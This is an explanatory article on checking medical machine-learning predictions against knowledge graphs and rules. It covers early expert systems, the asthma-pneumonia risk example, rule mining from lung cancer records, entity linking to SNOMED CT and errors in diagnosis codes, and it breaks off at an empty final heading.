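# Checking and explaining a machine-learning model's medical predictions with a knowledge graph: what the check can and cannot guarantee

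## What the check consists of and why anyone wants one

A predictive model in medicine is a program that takes information about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a doctor's notes, and returns a statement about that patient's condition, prospects or treatment. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded answers from past cases as closely as possible. The most accurate models now in use are deep neural networks, which Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, call "opaque black boxes with very good results". A clinician can see the input and the output, but not which patterns in the training data led to the answer.

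One safeguard is to check each prediction against medical knowledge that people have recorded in a form a program can search, usually a knowledge graph. European law gives people another reason to want a safeguard like this. Barbosa and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with enough information for users to interpret the outputs and oversee the system, but it doesn't prescribe a method, and a check against a graph is one of several options.

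### What a model returns and what a graph holds

How much work the check takes depends on the form of the prediction. A chest X-ray classifier returns a label, such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), which a program can look up in the graph almost directly. A risk model returns a probability, such as a 4% chance that a patient with pneumonia will die, which can conflict with the graph only once someone decides what counts as low. A prescribing aid returns a recommendation, such as a course of amoxicillin. A large language model returns free text, which may combine a diagnosis, the grounds for it and a treatment in one paragraph, and these have to be separated before they can be compared with the graph.

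A knowledge graph stores medical facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "aspirin, treats, headache". The same item can appear in many triples, so a program can move from a drug to the disease it treats and on to that disease's complications. An ontology defines the kinds of things and relations that the graph may contain and arranges them in a hierarchy, in which viral meningitis, for example, is a kind of infection. SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, serves this purpose in Britain's National Health Service, which uses it to harmonise the codes of different record systems (Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine*).

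A rule is an if-then statement from which a program can derive facts that nobody entered. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues give a deliberately simple example: if an X-ray shows an enlarged heart and an obscured diaphragm, then the patient has a pleural effusion. A rule can also use the conclusions of other rules. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) gives an example in which one rule infers serious trouble inside the head from a patient's raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision and nausea. Another excludes a haemorrhage because a CT scan shows no bleeding or swelling. A third combines the two results and suggests a stroke caused by a blocked vessel.

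A constraint, by contrast, derives nothing. It states what the data must or must not contain, and a program reports any record that breaks it. The difference is easiest to see where the medical content is the same. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, had a rule that a male patient is not pregnant, and from "male" it filled in "not pregnant" without asking. Written as a constraint, the same knowledge would forbid any record that describes a patient as both male and pregnant. (Both versions go wrong for a pregnant transgender man whose record gives his sex as male. Even a rule that looks like a definition can take something for granted.)

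### From prediction to verdict

Suppose the record of a patient with pneumonia lists a penicillin allergy, and a language model reads the record and recommends amoxicillin. This recommendation is the prediction to be checked. A translation program picks out the drug's name and matches it to the graph's item for amoxicillin, then does the same for the allergy. The graph contains the triple "amoxicillin, is a kind of, penicillin" and a rule that every drug in a class is unsuitable for a patient allergic to that class. A reasoning program combines the facts with the rule and derives that amoxicillin is unsuitable for this patient.

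The verdict is therefore "contradicted". It would have been "supported" if the graph had implied the recommendation, and "silent" if the graph had implied neither the recommendation nor its negation. The hospital's software then has to act on the verdict, perhaps by withholding the recommendation or showing it with a warning. Finally, the clinician gets an explanation consisting of the allergy entry, the triple and the rule. This justification gives the reasons against the recommendation but does not show what caused the model to suggest amoxicillin.

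Errors early in this sequence carry through to the end. If a nurse types "pen allergic" in a free-text note and the translation program fails to match it, the rule never applies. The check then finds no conflict, which can look like approval on a busy screen.

Developers can also put medical knowledge into the model itself. Both approaches are forms of neurosymbolic AI, which combines learned models with explicit symbols and rules, and the survey by Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues has examples of each. Glauer and colleagues trained a model on tasks drawn from ChEBI, an ontology of chemicals, before training it to predict toxicity. The toxicity training then took less time, and the model gave more weight to meaningful chemical groups. Fenske and colleagues designed a patient-monitoring system that keeps the neural networks separate from the explicit rules. The networks find patterns in vital signs,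 and the rules then determine whether the patient needs attention. They tried the design only on a proof-of-concept example.

The check discussed here compares a prediction with the knowledge graph after the model has made it, as in the monitoring design. It suits a hospital that has bought a model it cannot open or retrain, and it lets a person see the prediction together with the rule it was checked against. Using the knowledge during training instead may make the model better on average, but nobody can tell from the model's numbers whether a particular prediction is consistent with that knowledge. Checking afterwards does not improve the model, so it will keep making mistakes.

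### The expert systems

Medical programs that reason from written rules are about half a century old. Expert systems answered questions in a narrow field by applying rules that specialists had supplied. The best known in medicine is MYCIN, built at Stanford to advise on bacterial infections, which began as a check on physicians' prescriptions. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by its builders, recounts that Stanford already had a program that warned of drug interactions, and the group wanted another to monitor antibiotic prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones. The chapter cites a study that found such prescriptions were common. In a 500-bed hospital where 340 patients were on antibiotics, a panel of experts judged only 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

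The group soon realised that a program would need expert knowledge of choosing antibiotics to identify bad prescriptions. It would also have needed data from three separate computers. So they built a consultation program that prompted the doctor for information instead. Anyone who builds a check today faces at least part of the same difficulty. A single rule can flag a drug the patient is allergic to, but judging whether a drug is the right one takes most of what a specialist knows.

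According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*, MYCIN had about 500 rules and gave the doctor a ranked list of possible bacteria, with reasons and a recommended treatment. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, its builders reported that plain triples and if-then rules were enough for expert-level performance. But the rules were hard to maintain because every kind of knowledge took the same form. Definitions (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods) looked the same as causal facts (streptomycin can cause deafness) and chance associations (such as a surplus of left-handed patients among the *E. coli* infections at one hospital). A person revising the rules could not tell from their form which held everywhere and which were local coincidences. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* attributes the problem to the unwritten models of disease behind the rules, and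 argues that making them explicit would make the system easier to understand and modify.

The builders also conceded that nobody could guarantee the rules were correct or complete. They retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978 without ever running the trial they had planned on hospital wards. They attributed this to what they had learned about bringing such a program into clinical use, not to poor advice, since their evaluations had found the program's decisions excellent.

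INTERNIST-1, begun at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, aimed to cover all of internal medicine. Myers, in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, says one motive was that the field had grown beyond what any one person could know. Some of what the project stored would now pass for a knowledge graph. For example, its entry for alcoholic hepatitis records that the disease causes hepatic encephalopathy and predisposes to Mallory-Weiss syndrome. Collecting such facts took about 50 person-years, according to Miller (2010) in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. To describe one disease, a contributor read 50 to 250 journal articles over two to four weeks of full-time work. The description then needed updating, because the known findings of a typical disease change by 1–3% a year. Treatments change much faster, with a half-life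 of a few years, so Miller advises choosing a subject in which knowledge changes no faster than the project can update it.

The successor program, Quick Medical Reference, included a function much like the modern check. A doctor entered a diagnosis, and the program listed the patient's findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and the findings worth looking for next. Later systems did the same for prescriptions. The French ASTI project, described in *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, turned guidelines on conditions such as hypertension and diabetes into rules that critique a physician's prescriptions. Its developers ran 202 clinical cases and 2,392 smaller test cases, and by the end of development the program passed them all. They also drew most of the rules as decision trees and found errors by reading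 through them. All these systems checked a human's judgment. Checking a statistical model instead requires little change to the machinery, but it changes what a conflict can mean.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The standard illustration comes from a project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. Several institutions were testing whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived; a coin toss scores 0.5.)

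Another team on the project was training a less accurate system that produced a list of readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls taking this rule to the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor. After some thought, they said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted those with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that learned this pattern and was then used to decide admissions could have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

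Nobody saw the asthma pattern in the neural networks, but the team inferred that the networks must have learned it because the rule learner had. They could have repaired the networks for asthma, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they decided against using them because they could not tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was protective. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could find the weight on asthma and change it.

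Twenty years later, the worry proved well founded. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. They trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so that a person can inspect every part. It scored slightly better than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), but it too had learned that asthma lowers risk. It had also learned this about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. The researchers again suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was the reason, though they had not confirmed it.

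Doctors did the checking in this case, without a knowledge graph, and they could do it because one of the models was readable. An automatic check is the obvious substitute when nobody can read the model, but it would have needed the right kind of knowledge. A triple such as "asthma, raises the risk of death from, pneumonia" would not have been enough, because it does not contradict a low estimate for a particular patient. A healthy 25-year-old with asthma may still be at low risk. A conflict appears only if the graph also contains a rule about the decision, such as one that no patient with both pneumonia and asthma goes home before a physician has reviewed the case. That rule would not have caught mistakes involving chest pain, or anything else the team feared but could not name, because a check catches only the mistakes for which someone has written down the relevant medical knowledge.

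A conflict still needs interpreting. The model's predictions were right for the patients in the records, who had all received the usual care, and the doctors were right about what would happen to asthmatics without it. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future costs would want the model as it was, because it predicts who will survive, but a hospital deciding whom to admit must not use it that way. A warning about an asthmatic patient might save a life at the hospital, but for the insurer it would be a false contradiction, meaning a conflict reported when the prediction was right.

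More data of the same kind would not have settled the matter either. The asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so the model's low risk estimates for them looked accurate. If anyone had scored a check against those records, most of its warnings about asthmatics would have counted as mistakes.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Once people agree on what makes a prediction wrong for the purpose at hand, they can measure how well a check finds the wrong ones. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong predictions that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct predictions that it flags. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong.

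Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse. INTERNIST-1 kept them separate by storing two numbers for every finding in a disease. Miller likens the first, on a scale of 1 to 5, to sensitivity, and the second, on a scale of 0 to 5, to positive predictive value. Fever in alcoholic hepatitis scores 4 on the first and 0 on the second, because most patients with the disease have a fever, but so many other things cause fever that it is hardly evidence of the disease.

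The same gap occurs in a check, and its size depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 predictions wrong, and a check flags 60 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones. The check's sensitivity is 60%, its false-alarm rate is 5%, and its positive predictive value is 60 out of 105, or 57%. If a better model gets only 20 of 1,000 predictions wrong, the same check, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, flags 12 wrong predictions and 49 correct ones. Its positive predictive value drops to 20%, so four warnings in five are false.

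## Choosing the medical knowledge and writing it as rules

Before a check can flag anything, someone must choose the graph's medical statements and write them in a form a program can apply. Statements differ in which predictions they can contradict, so even a very large graph may not help check most of the predictions that matter to a hospital.

### Definitions, associations and recommendations

Viral pneumonia is by definition an infection, so if a model labels a patient both "viral pneumonia" and "no infection", at least one of the labels is wrong, whatever else is true of the patient. When a model's diagnoses or other labels contradict a definition, the model has almost certainly made a mistake, but a good model probably makes few mistakes this crude.

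An empirical association is a measure of how often two things occur together, such as smoking and lung cancer. Like the link between asthma and deaths from pneumonia, it cannot contradict a prediction about one patient, but it can be evidence against a model's probabilities when the same error affects many similar patients. An example would be a model that predicts a lower risk of lung cancer for smokers as a group than for non-smokers.

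A recommendation is about what clinicians should do, so it can contradict a proposed treatment but not a forecast. For example, a rule against prescribing penicillins to patients allergic to them conflicts with a program that proposes amoxicillin for such a patient. It doesn't conflict with a program that predicts a doctor will prescribe amoxicillin, and that prediction may be correct. If a graph stores both the proposal and the prediction as "patient, has drug, amoxicillin", they can't be told apart. The graph needs one relation for the drugs patients received and another for the drugs they should receive.

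### Where the statements come from

Terminologies mostly supply definitions. SNOMED CT gives each concept names, a place in a hierarchy and often defining relations, such as the substance that causes a kind of poisoning. SNOMED International's *2023 Annual Report* gives a total of 364,488 active concepts in SNOMED CT. The organisation added 7,965 concepts that year and changed 11,226, about 3% of the total. It also completed 95% of the 4,367 content requests it received.

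A new edition of SNOMED CT appears every month, and much of the work is routine maintenance. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) reports that the editors revised the names of more than 100 concepts involving ethanol, gave 429 concepts a synonym with the British spelling "sulphate", and retired 54 concepts from the map that links SNOMED CT to ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Some known errors remain after the editors have agreed on a fix, either because the monthly cycle leaves too little time or because the change might destabilise the vocabulary. A hospital doesn't have to do this maintenance itself, but its staff must still check whether any local rule refers to a concept that has changed or been removed.

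The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), maintained by the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), matches the names that different vocabularies use for the same thing. According to NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026), it covers about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies, including SNOMED CT. NLM updated 32 English sources and 49 translations for that release. The UMLS is useful for looking up what a word in a record refers to, but it consists mostly of names and hierarchies, so a builder will need another source to determine whether a treatment suits a patient.

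Drug databases hold facts about medicines, including their targets in the body and their interactions. DrugBank, which a Canadian company curates, listed about 1.4 million interacting pairs of drugs in its 2024 version. Rivas, Collarana and colleagues (2024), in *A neuro-symbolic system over knowledge graphs for link prediction*, took interactions between lung cancer patients' drugs from DrugBank and wrote rules to derive more. In their simplified example, if drug A interacts with B, and B interacts with C, the program infers that A interacts with C. This could be true if A raises the level of B in the blood and the extra B affects C, but many interactions don't chain like this. Rivas and colleagues wanted the derived interactions to help a model predict whether a treatment will work. An occasional wrong interaction may do little harm there, but the derived interactions would be weak grounds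 for overruling a prescription.

Research graphs combine many such sources. PrimeKG, which a group at Harvard published in 2023, merges 20 of them into about four million relations and covers 17,080 diseases. It records which drugs doctors use for a disease and which ones they should avoid, so it can contradict some treatment proposals. But a merged graph doesn't include later changes to its sources until somebody rebuilds it.

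All of these are expensive to maintain. Zhang, Idnay and Weng (2026), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging AI for Scalable and Extensible Biomedical Knowledge Management*, write that conventional knowledge stores are often static and that updating or extending them has "formidable costs", as the builders of INTERNIST-1 found. One newer method they survey turns the graph into lists of numbers from which a program can guess missing facts. This helps with prediction but leaves no readable rule to show a clinician. Other groups use language models to extract facts from text. Fang and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 build a classification of drug uses from drug labels. That output is readable, but someone still has to check it.

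Clinical guidelines are the main source for recommendations. A medical society or public agency convenes a panel, which reviews the trials and usually grades both its advice and the evidence behind it. The panel publishes the result as prose, so the builder has to translate it into rules, as the ASTI project did. This can produce few rules, and the lung cancer system used as the main example below had only four constraints based on guidelines.

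### Mining a rule from patient records

A builder can also have a program search patient records for patterns and write them as rules. *VISE* (Purohit, Chudasama and colleagues, 2024) did this with a rule-mining program called AMIE, using a graph of lung cancer patients that recorded each person's cancer stage, gene mutations, treatments and drugs. A program like this starts from a conclusion, such as "the patient's drug is nivolumab", and adds conditions one at a time. It counts the patients who fit each version of the rule and drops versions that fit too few.

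One rule it found was that if a patient has stage IV lung cancer and received immunotherapy, then the patient's drug is nivolumab. (A diagram in the paper has stage IIIA instead. The two are not interchangeable, since surgeons can remove some stage IIIA tumours, while stage IV cancer has spread to other parts of the body.)

Three numbers describe how well the rule fits the records. Its support is the number of patients who meet the conditions and have nivolumab in their record, which is 40. Its confidence is the share of patients meeting the conditions who have nivolumab in their record:

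confidence = 40 ÷ 49 = 0.816

The third number allows for gaps in the graph. Ordinary confidence counts every patient without a nivolumab entry against the rule, which amounts to a closed-world reading. The partial completeness assumption is that if the graph lists any drug for a patient, it lists all of them. A patient with other drugs but no nivolumab still counts against the rule. A patient with no drugs listed at all drops out of the sum, because the likeliest explanation is that nobody entered them:

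confidence under partial completeness = 40 ÷ 48 = 0.833

Purohit and colleagues give the support and both confidence values. The denominators 49 and 48 are inferred, but they are the only whole numbers that give those values with a support of 40. When the researchers applied the rule to the smallest of their three graphs, it predicted nivolumab for nine patients who had no such entry, which matches the difference between 49 and 40.

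The partial completeness assumption works well for a relation like date of birth, which has only one value per patient, but less well for drugs, because a patient may receive several. A hospital may record the chemotherapy it gave but have no record of an infusion at another clinic, and the formula then wrongly counts that patient against the rule.

Forty-nine patients is also a small group. If they were a random sample, the true share receiving nivolumab could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. The larger graphs may not narrow that range. They have 13,097 and 20,581 triples, exactly seven and eleven times the 1,871 in the smallest graph, which suggests that they contain copies of the same records. Copying patient records multiplies a rule's support without adding evidence.

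### What doctors did and what they should do

Nivolumab is an immunotherapy, an antibody that stops tumours from switching off the immune cells that attack them. The mined rule therefore predicts which immunotherapy a patient received, given that they received one. If four in five immunotherapy patients at every stage received nivolumab, the condition about stage IV would not improve the prediction. The rule would reflect a prescribing habit, which might change if the hospital switched to a rival drug.

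Another of the mined rules has a confidence of 0.971 under partial completeness and is further from medical advice. Under this rule, a patient whose cancer progressed after receiving pembrolizumab, a drug similar to nivolumab, has no mutation in EGFR, a gene that drives some lung cancers when it mutates. The drug has no effect on the gene, but doctors often test for the mutation first and choose the drug based on the result, so the treatment indicates what the result was. A check that used this rule could flag a correct positive test as an error because the patient's treatment was unusual.

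The nine patients without a nivolumab entry may be another example of the same process. Purohit and colleagues checked the rule's predictions for these patients against constraints based on guidelines, one of which rules out nivolumab for patients with an EGFR mutation. Five predictions passed and four failed. The records don't include the doctors' reasons, but the doctors may well have withheld nivolumab from those four patients because of the mutation. If so, the miner counted good practice as evidence against the rule and left out the exception the doctors were following.

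Finding a related publication does not show that a rule describing what doctors do is also good advice. Purohit and colleagues list publications beside their rules, including a 2017 trial by Carbone and colleagues beside the nivolumab rule. That trial compared nivolumab with chemotherapy as the first treatment for advanced lung cancer, and nivolumab did not significantly lengthen the time before the disease progressed. The trial confirms that doctors have given nivolumab to such patients, but it gives no reason to prefer the drug to chemotherapy.

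A mined rule can still be useful in a check if it states only the pattern found in the data. For example, it is reasonable to show "Most similar patients here received nivolumab" beside a model's proposal, but the recommendation "This patient should receive nivolumab" needs support from a guideline or a trial.

### Mining constraints to find errors in the data

Records of past practice are better suited to finding mistakes in the records themselves. *Rule-augmented constraint learning for semantic error detection in MIMIC-III knowledge graph* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with MIMIC-III, a large collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The researchers looked for semantic errors, which are entries in the correct format that contradict medical knowledge, such as a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease in a newborn.

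Ordinary rule mining produces many redundant or clinically irrelevant rules, particularly when the data include numbers such as ages and laboratory values. The researchers kept the rules with high confidence, filtered them and turned them into constraints in two ways. One uses disjoint classes, groups that cannot share a member. If a diagnosis occurs almost only in newborns, an 80-year-old with that diagnosis breaks the constraint, because no newborn can also be an elderly patient. The other method sorts numbers into clusters before mining, so that a rule can refer to the many patients with high potassium rather than the few with exactly the same level.

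The researchers compared the results with constraints written by experts and also asked large language models to judge the results. Filtering kept rules that agreed with established medical knowledge. The language models confirmed only some of the rules built on the numerical clusters as clinically relevant, so a person would need to review these rules before a hospital relied on them.

This kind of mining works when errors are rare. If a hospital's software had stored most potassium values in the wrong unit, the mined constraint would accept those values and flag the correct ones.

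### From a caution to a ban

Rules that people write from guidelines can go wrong in a different way, because the meaning may shift during translation. For example, Purohit and colleagues state in a diagram that nivolumab is "NOT typically used" in patients with an EGFR mutation. In the text, they write that experts recommend that it "should be avoided", and in describing the experiment, they give a constraint that such patients "should not take" it. When a predicted prescription breaks the constraint, their program adds a triple to the patient's record with "NoNivolumab" as its object.

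Each version is stronger than the one before. "Not typically used" describes what doctors usually do, so it is an association. "Should be avoided" is a recommendation that leaves room for judgement, and "should not take" leaves none. The graph then stores the triple alongside the patient's age and sex as though it were the same kind of fact. A reader of the graph cannot tell that it began as a remark about usual practice.

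The caution makes medical sense because tumours with common EGFR mutations usually respond well to drugs aimed at the mutation and poorly to nivolumab and similar drugs. But the US prescribing information of October 2015 allowed a patient with an EGFR mutation to receive nivolumab if the cancer had progressed after both platinum chemotherapy and an approved drug aimed at the mutation. The unconditional ban would contradict a proposal to give nivolumab to a patient who met those conditions.

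A permitted treatment can still offer little benefit. In the CheckMate 722 trial (Mok et al., 2024), patients whose cancer had progressed on a drug targeting EGFR received chemotherapy with or without nivolumab. Half of those given nivolumab had progressed or died by 5.6 months, compared with 5.4 months on chemotherapy alone, and the trial did not show a significant benefit. A warning would therefore still be reasonable for a patient who meets the exception, as long as it describes the evidence of benefit as weak and doesn't present the treatment as prohibited.

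The term "EGFR-positive" also covers many different mutations. Purohit and colleagues cite a case report by Hadfield and colleagues about a patient with two particular EGFR mutations whose cancer responded to pembrolizumab. One case doesn't justify dropping the caution, but it is a reason to record which mutations the evidence covers and to give clinicians some way to override the rule.

### Writing the exception, the evidence and the date into the rule

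A more careful version of the constraint would keep all this information with the rule. It might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Applies to | A proposal to give nivolumab for advanced non-small-cell lung cancer with an EGFR mutation |
| Result | Advise against, and ask for an oncologist's review |
| Exception | The cancer has progressed after platinum chemotherapy and after an approved drug aimed at EGFR |
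| Result under the exception | Permitted, with a note that evidence of benefit is weak |
| Sources | US prescribing information for the exception; CheckMate 722 for the note |
| Dates of sources | October 2015; 2024 |
| Last review | Name of the oncologist who last compared the rule with current guidance, and the date |

The last row matters because cancer treatment changes quickly. The 2015 wording is an example of how to write an exception, but the oncologist should replace it wherever it differs from the current label or guideline.

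A plain triple can only link two things, so it has no room for these details. One solution is to give each medical claim its own entry in the graph, with the details attached. Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed (2026), in *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph*, built a small cardiovascular graph this way, with 257 claims and 15 sources of evidence. The claim that ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs, lower blood pressure has an entry with its own identifier and fields for the level of evidence, the confidence, the population, the context and the period to which the claim applies. The graph can store a claim once even when several studies support it. An explanation can also cite the identifier, so a clinician can trace a warning back to the papers behind it.

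The approach is older than language models. Mumtaz and colleagues trace it to nanopublications, which package a single scientific claim with its source so that others can cite the claim on its own. ClinGen, a database that links genes to diseases, grades the validity of each link and cites the papers that support or dispute it. A builder can therefore use an existing format and focus on the medical content.

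These fields have no effect unless the checking program uses them. For instance, someone has to program it to show a weaker warning when the evidence is weak, or to stop applying a rule after its review date. SHACL, the constraint language that Purohit and colleagues used, can help with grading the warnings, since it lets the writer of a constraint label a breach as information, a warning or a violation.

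Exceptions also make a rule depend on more data. The simple ban needs only the proposed drug and the result of a gene test. The version in the table also needs the type and stage of the cancer, the earlier treatments and whether the disease progressed after them. If a patient received the earlier drugs at another hospital, the record may not mention them, and the program will then advise against a treatment that the exception permits. The builder can have the program ask the clinician about earlier treatment before it gives a verdict, as MYCIN did when it lacked a fact, but each question takes the clinician's time.

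## Translating predictions and patient records into the graph's terms

A checking program can apply a rule only to definite statements about the prediction and the patient. Diagnostic labels and drug recommendations are nearly in that form already, but probabilities and most of what clinicians write in a patient's record need translating first.

### Predictions that are probabilities

If a model predicts that a patient has a 32% risk of death, no single fact can contradict the prediction, because it is compatible with the patient either dying or surviving.

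Researchers can also test such a prediction by collecting many patients to whom the model gave a risk near 32% and counting how many died. If half of them did, the model's probabilities are wrong, although researchers learn little from this about any one patient. Another test is to make a single value in one patient's data worse and run the model again. For this, researchers need to know only which way the risk should move, not the correct risk.

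In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care measurements. With guidance from doctors, they created test patients whose vital signs were severely abnormal or getting rapidly worse, because ordinary test data contain few such cases. The models failed to detect 66% of the injuries. TechTarget, a trade publication, reports that the models also overestimated the risk from moderate injuries, underestimated it from severe ones and raised no alert for abnormally slow breathing or low blood sugar.

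A check could run the same test on each new patient, but the expected direction of change comes from medical knowledge and can mislead. The pneumonia models that predicted a lower risk for asthmatics would fail the test, even though their predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual care. Changing one value and leaving the rest alone can also produce a combination of values that no real patient could have.

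Hospitals often turn a probability into an assertion by setting a threshold. If the threshold is 30%, a patient at 32% is labeled "high risk" and one at 29% is not. To choose their threshold, Pias and colleagues adjusted the models' outputs to match observed death rates, tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and picked one that balanced missed deaths against false alarms. A threshold chosen this way has no medical meaning, and moving it changes which patients the check applies to. Storing the original probability and the threshold alongside the assertion is therefore safer.

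### Splitting text into single claims

Suppose a note from Wednesday 3 June 2026 reads "No hx of DM. Glucose 5.3 this am. Amox stopped Tues." A program has to turn it into something like this:

| Words in the note | Item in the graph | Status or value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No hx of DM" | Diabetes mellitus | Absent | Up to 3 June |
| "Glucose 5.3 this am" | Blood glucose | 5.3 mmol/L | Morning of 3 June |
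| "Amox stopped Tues" | Amoxicillin | Not taking | From 2 June |

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar form for claims, with a medical item, an attribute such as "dosage", a value and a time. Its rule-based program got all four parts right for 91.5% of claims in a hand-annotated sample. Common errors included leaving out the time and attaching a value to the wrong attribute.

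Some sentences contain no claim. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that 19.8% of the sentences in human-written hospital summaries could not be judged true or false. Most of these were incomplete or vague, and others were instructions or questions. When a language model rewrote the same summaries as short single claims, the share fell to 0.4%.

That improvement is partly cosmetic, because it shows that the rewritten claims can be checked but not that they mean what the doctor wrote. If the doctor writes "pneumonia?" and the program changes it to "the patient has pneumonia", the new claim can be checked, but the doctor never made it.

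### Entity linking

The program must then match each medical term to the right item in the graph. Abbreviations make this hard. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and only the surrounding words show which.

Davidson, Hardman and colleagues (2025), in *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge*, report a public competition to link passages in discharge notes to SNOMED CT concepts. Six annotators with clinical backgrounds marked 74,808 passages in 272 notes and linked them to 6,624 concepts. For each concept, the score is the number of characters that both the program and the annotators linked to it, divided by the number that either linked, so a perfect score is 1. The winning program averaged 0.42. The annotators' agreement with one another, about 0.85, is a rough upper limit for a program's score.

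A program loses marks for overlooking a term or marking too many characters, as well as for choosing the wrong concept, so these scores aren't percentages of correct links. They count rare concepts as heavily as common ones. The winner's score rises to 0.62 when concepts are weighted by how often they occur, but rare concepts remain a weakness. The winner scored 0.53 on concepts that appeared in its training notes and 0.27 on those that did not.

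General-purpose language models can make up codes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on linking the same notes. Between 11% and 19% of the codes the models produced did not exist in the current US edition of SNOMED CT. When the models chose from five candidates retrieved from the vocabulary, invented codes almost disappeared, but at best only about a fifth of the links matched the reference answers.

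Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing program, and they used that program to revise the reference answers, which they acknowledge favours it. The accuracy figures may therefore understate how well the language models did. The revision doesn't affect the share of invented codes, since a code is either in the edition or not, but newer models may invent fewer. Invented codes are the easiest errors to catch because nearly all of them fail the check digit built into every SNOMED CT code, whereas a real code for the wrong disease passes.

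Some terms have no correct match. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* (2026) reports that about 30% of the annotated terms in one widely used set of intensive-care notes have no identifier in the UMLS. The paper left those terms out when scoring its program. A hospital can't leave them out, so its program needs to be able to return "no match" instead of the nearest wrong answer. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) also cautions that scores from one collection of notes may not carry over to another. A hospital should therefore test the program on its own notes.

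### Negation, units and time

A correct link can still produce a false statement about a patient. The phrase "no history of diabetes" is correctly linked to diabetes, even though it means the patient has not had the disease. The organisers of the SNOMED CT competition left negation and time out of the task to keep it simple. Even a program with a perfect score would need a further step to record that the disease is absent, or that the patient's mother had it.

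A glucose of 5.3 mmol/L is the same as 96 mg/dL, but Zeba and colleagues' program flags any difference in value or unit, so the figures must be converted to the same unit first. Even with matching units, a diabetes rule written for one kind of glucose measurement can give the wrong answer for another.

Facts also last for different lengths of time. A penicillin allergy recorded in 2019 probably still matters, but a pregnancy recorded in 2019 is over. If the program drops the dates, it will treat both as current.

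### Diagnosis codes in the record

Using the diagnosis codes that hospitals already store instead of the notes may not avoid these problems, because those codes are also translations, made by people who often had billing or administration in mind.

*Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 studies that compared codes in administrative data with a better source, usually the patients' charts. The codes' sensitivity (the share of patients with a disease who had its code) ranged from 44% to 91% across the middle half of the results. Their positive predictive value (the share of patients with a code who had the disease) ranged from 59% to 91% across the same portion. The comparison sources were imperfect too, and the reviewers judged them to be at high risk of bias in 125 of the studies.

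A missing code is therefore weak evidence that a disease is absent. *Characteristics of influenza, SARS-CoV-2, and RSV surveillance systems that utilise ICD-coded data* reports that codes identified only 39% of influenza infections at a children's hospital in Berlin. A program that reads the codes under a closed-world assumption would conclude that the other 61% of infected patients did not have influenza.

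A code in a patient's record can also be wrong. *Improving the Accuracy and Precision of Disease Identification When Utilizing Ehr Data* reports a chart review of 1,007 patients with possible liver cancer, in which a single code for the disease was wrong 58% of the time. When the researchers required at least ten entries for liver cancer, and more entries for it than for all other cancers, the positive predictive value was 97.4%, and 92.3% in a separate sample.

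Requiring more than one diagnosis code before counting a patient as having a condition can exclude patients who do have it. *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, a chart review at UCLA, found that 90% of patients with at least one code for anaemia had the condition. Requiring two codes raised that share to 100% but excluded 32% of the patients. Since only about 10% had been wrongly coded, roughly two-thirds of those excluded must have had anaemia.

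### How the errors combine

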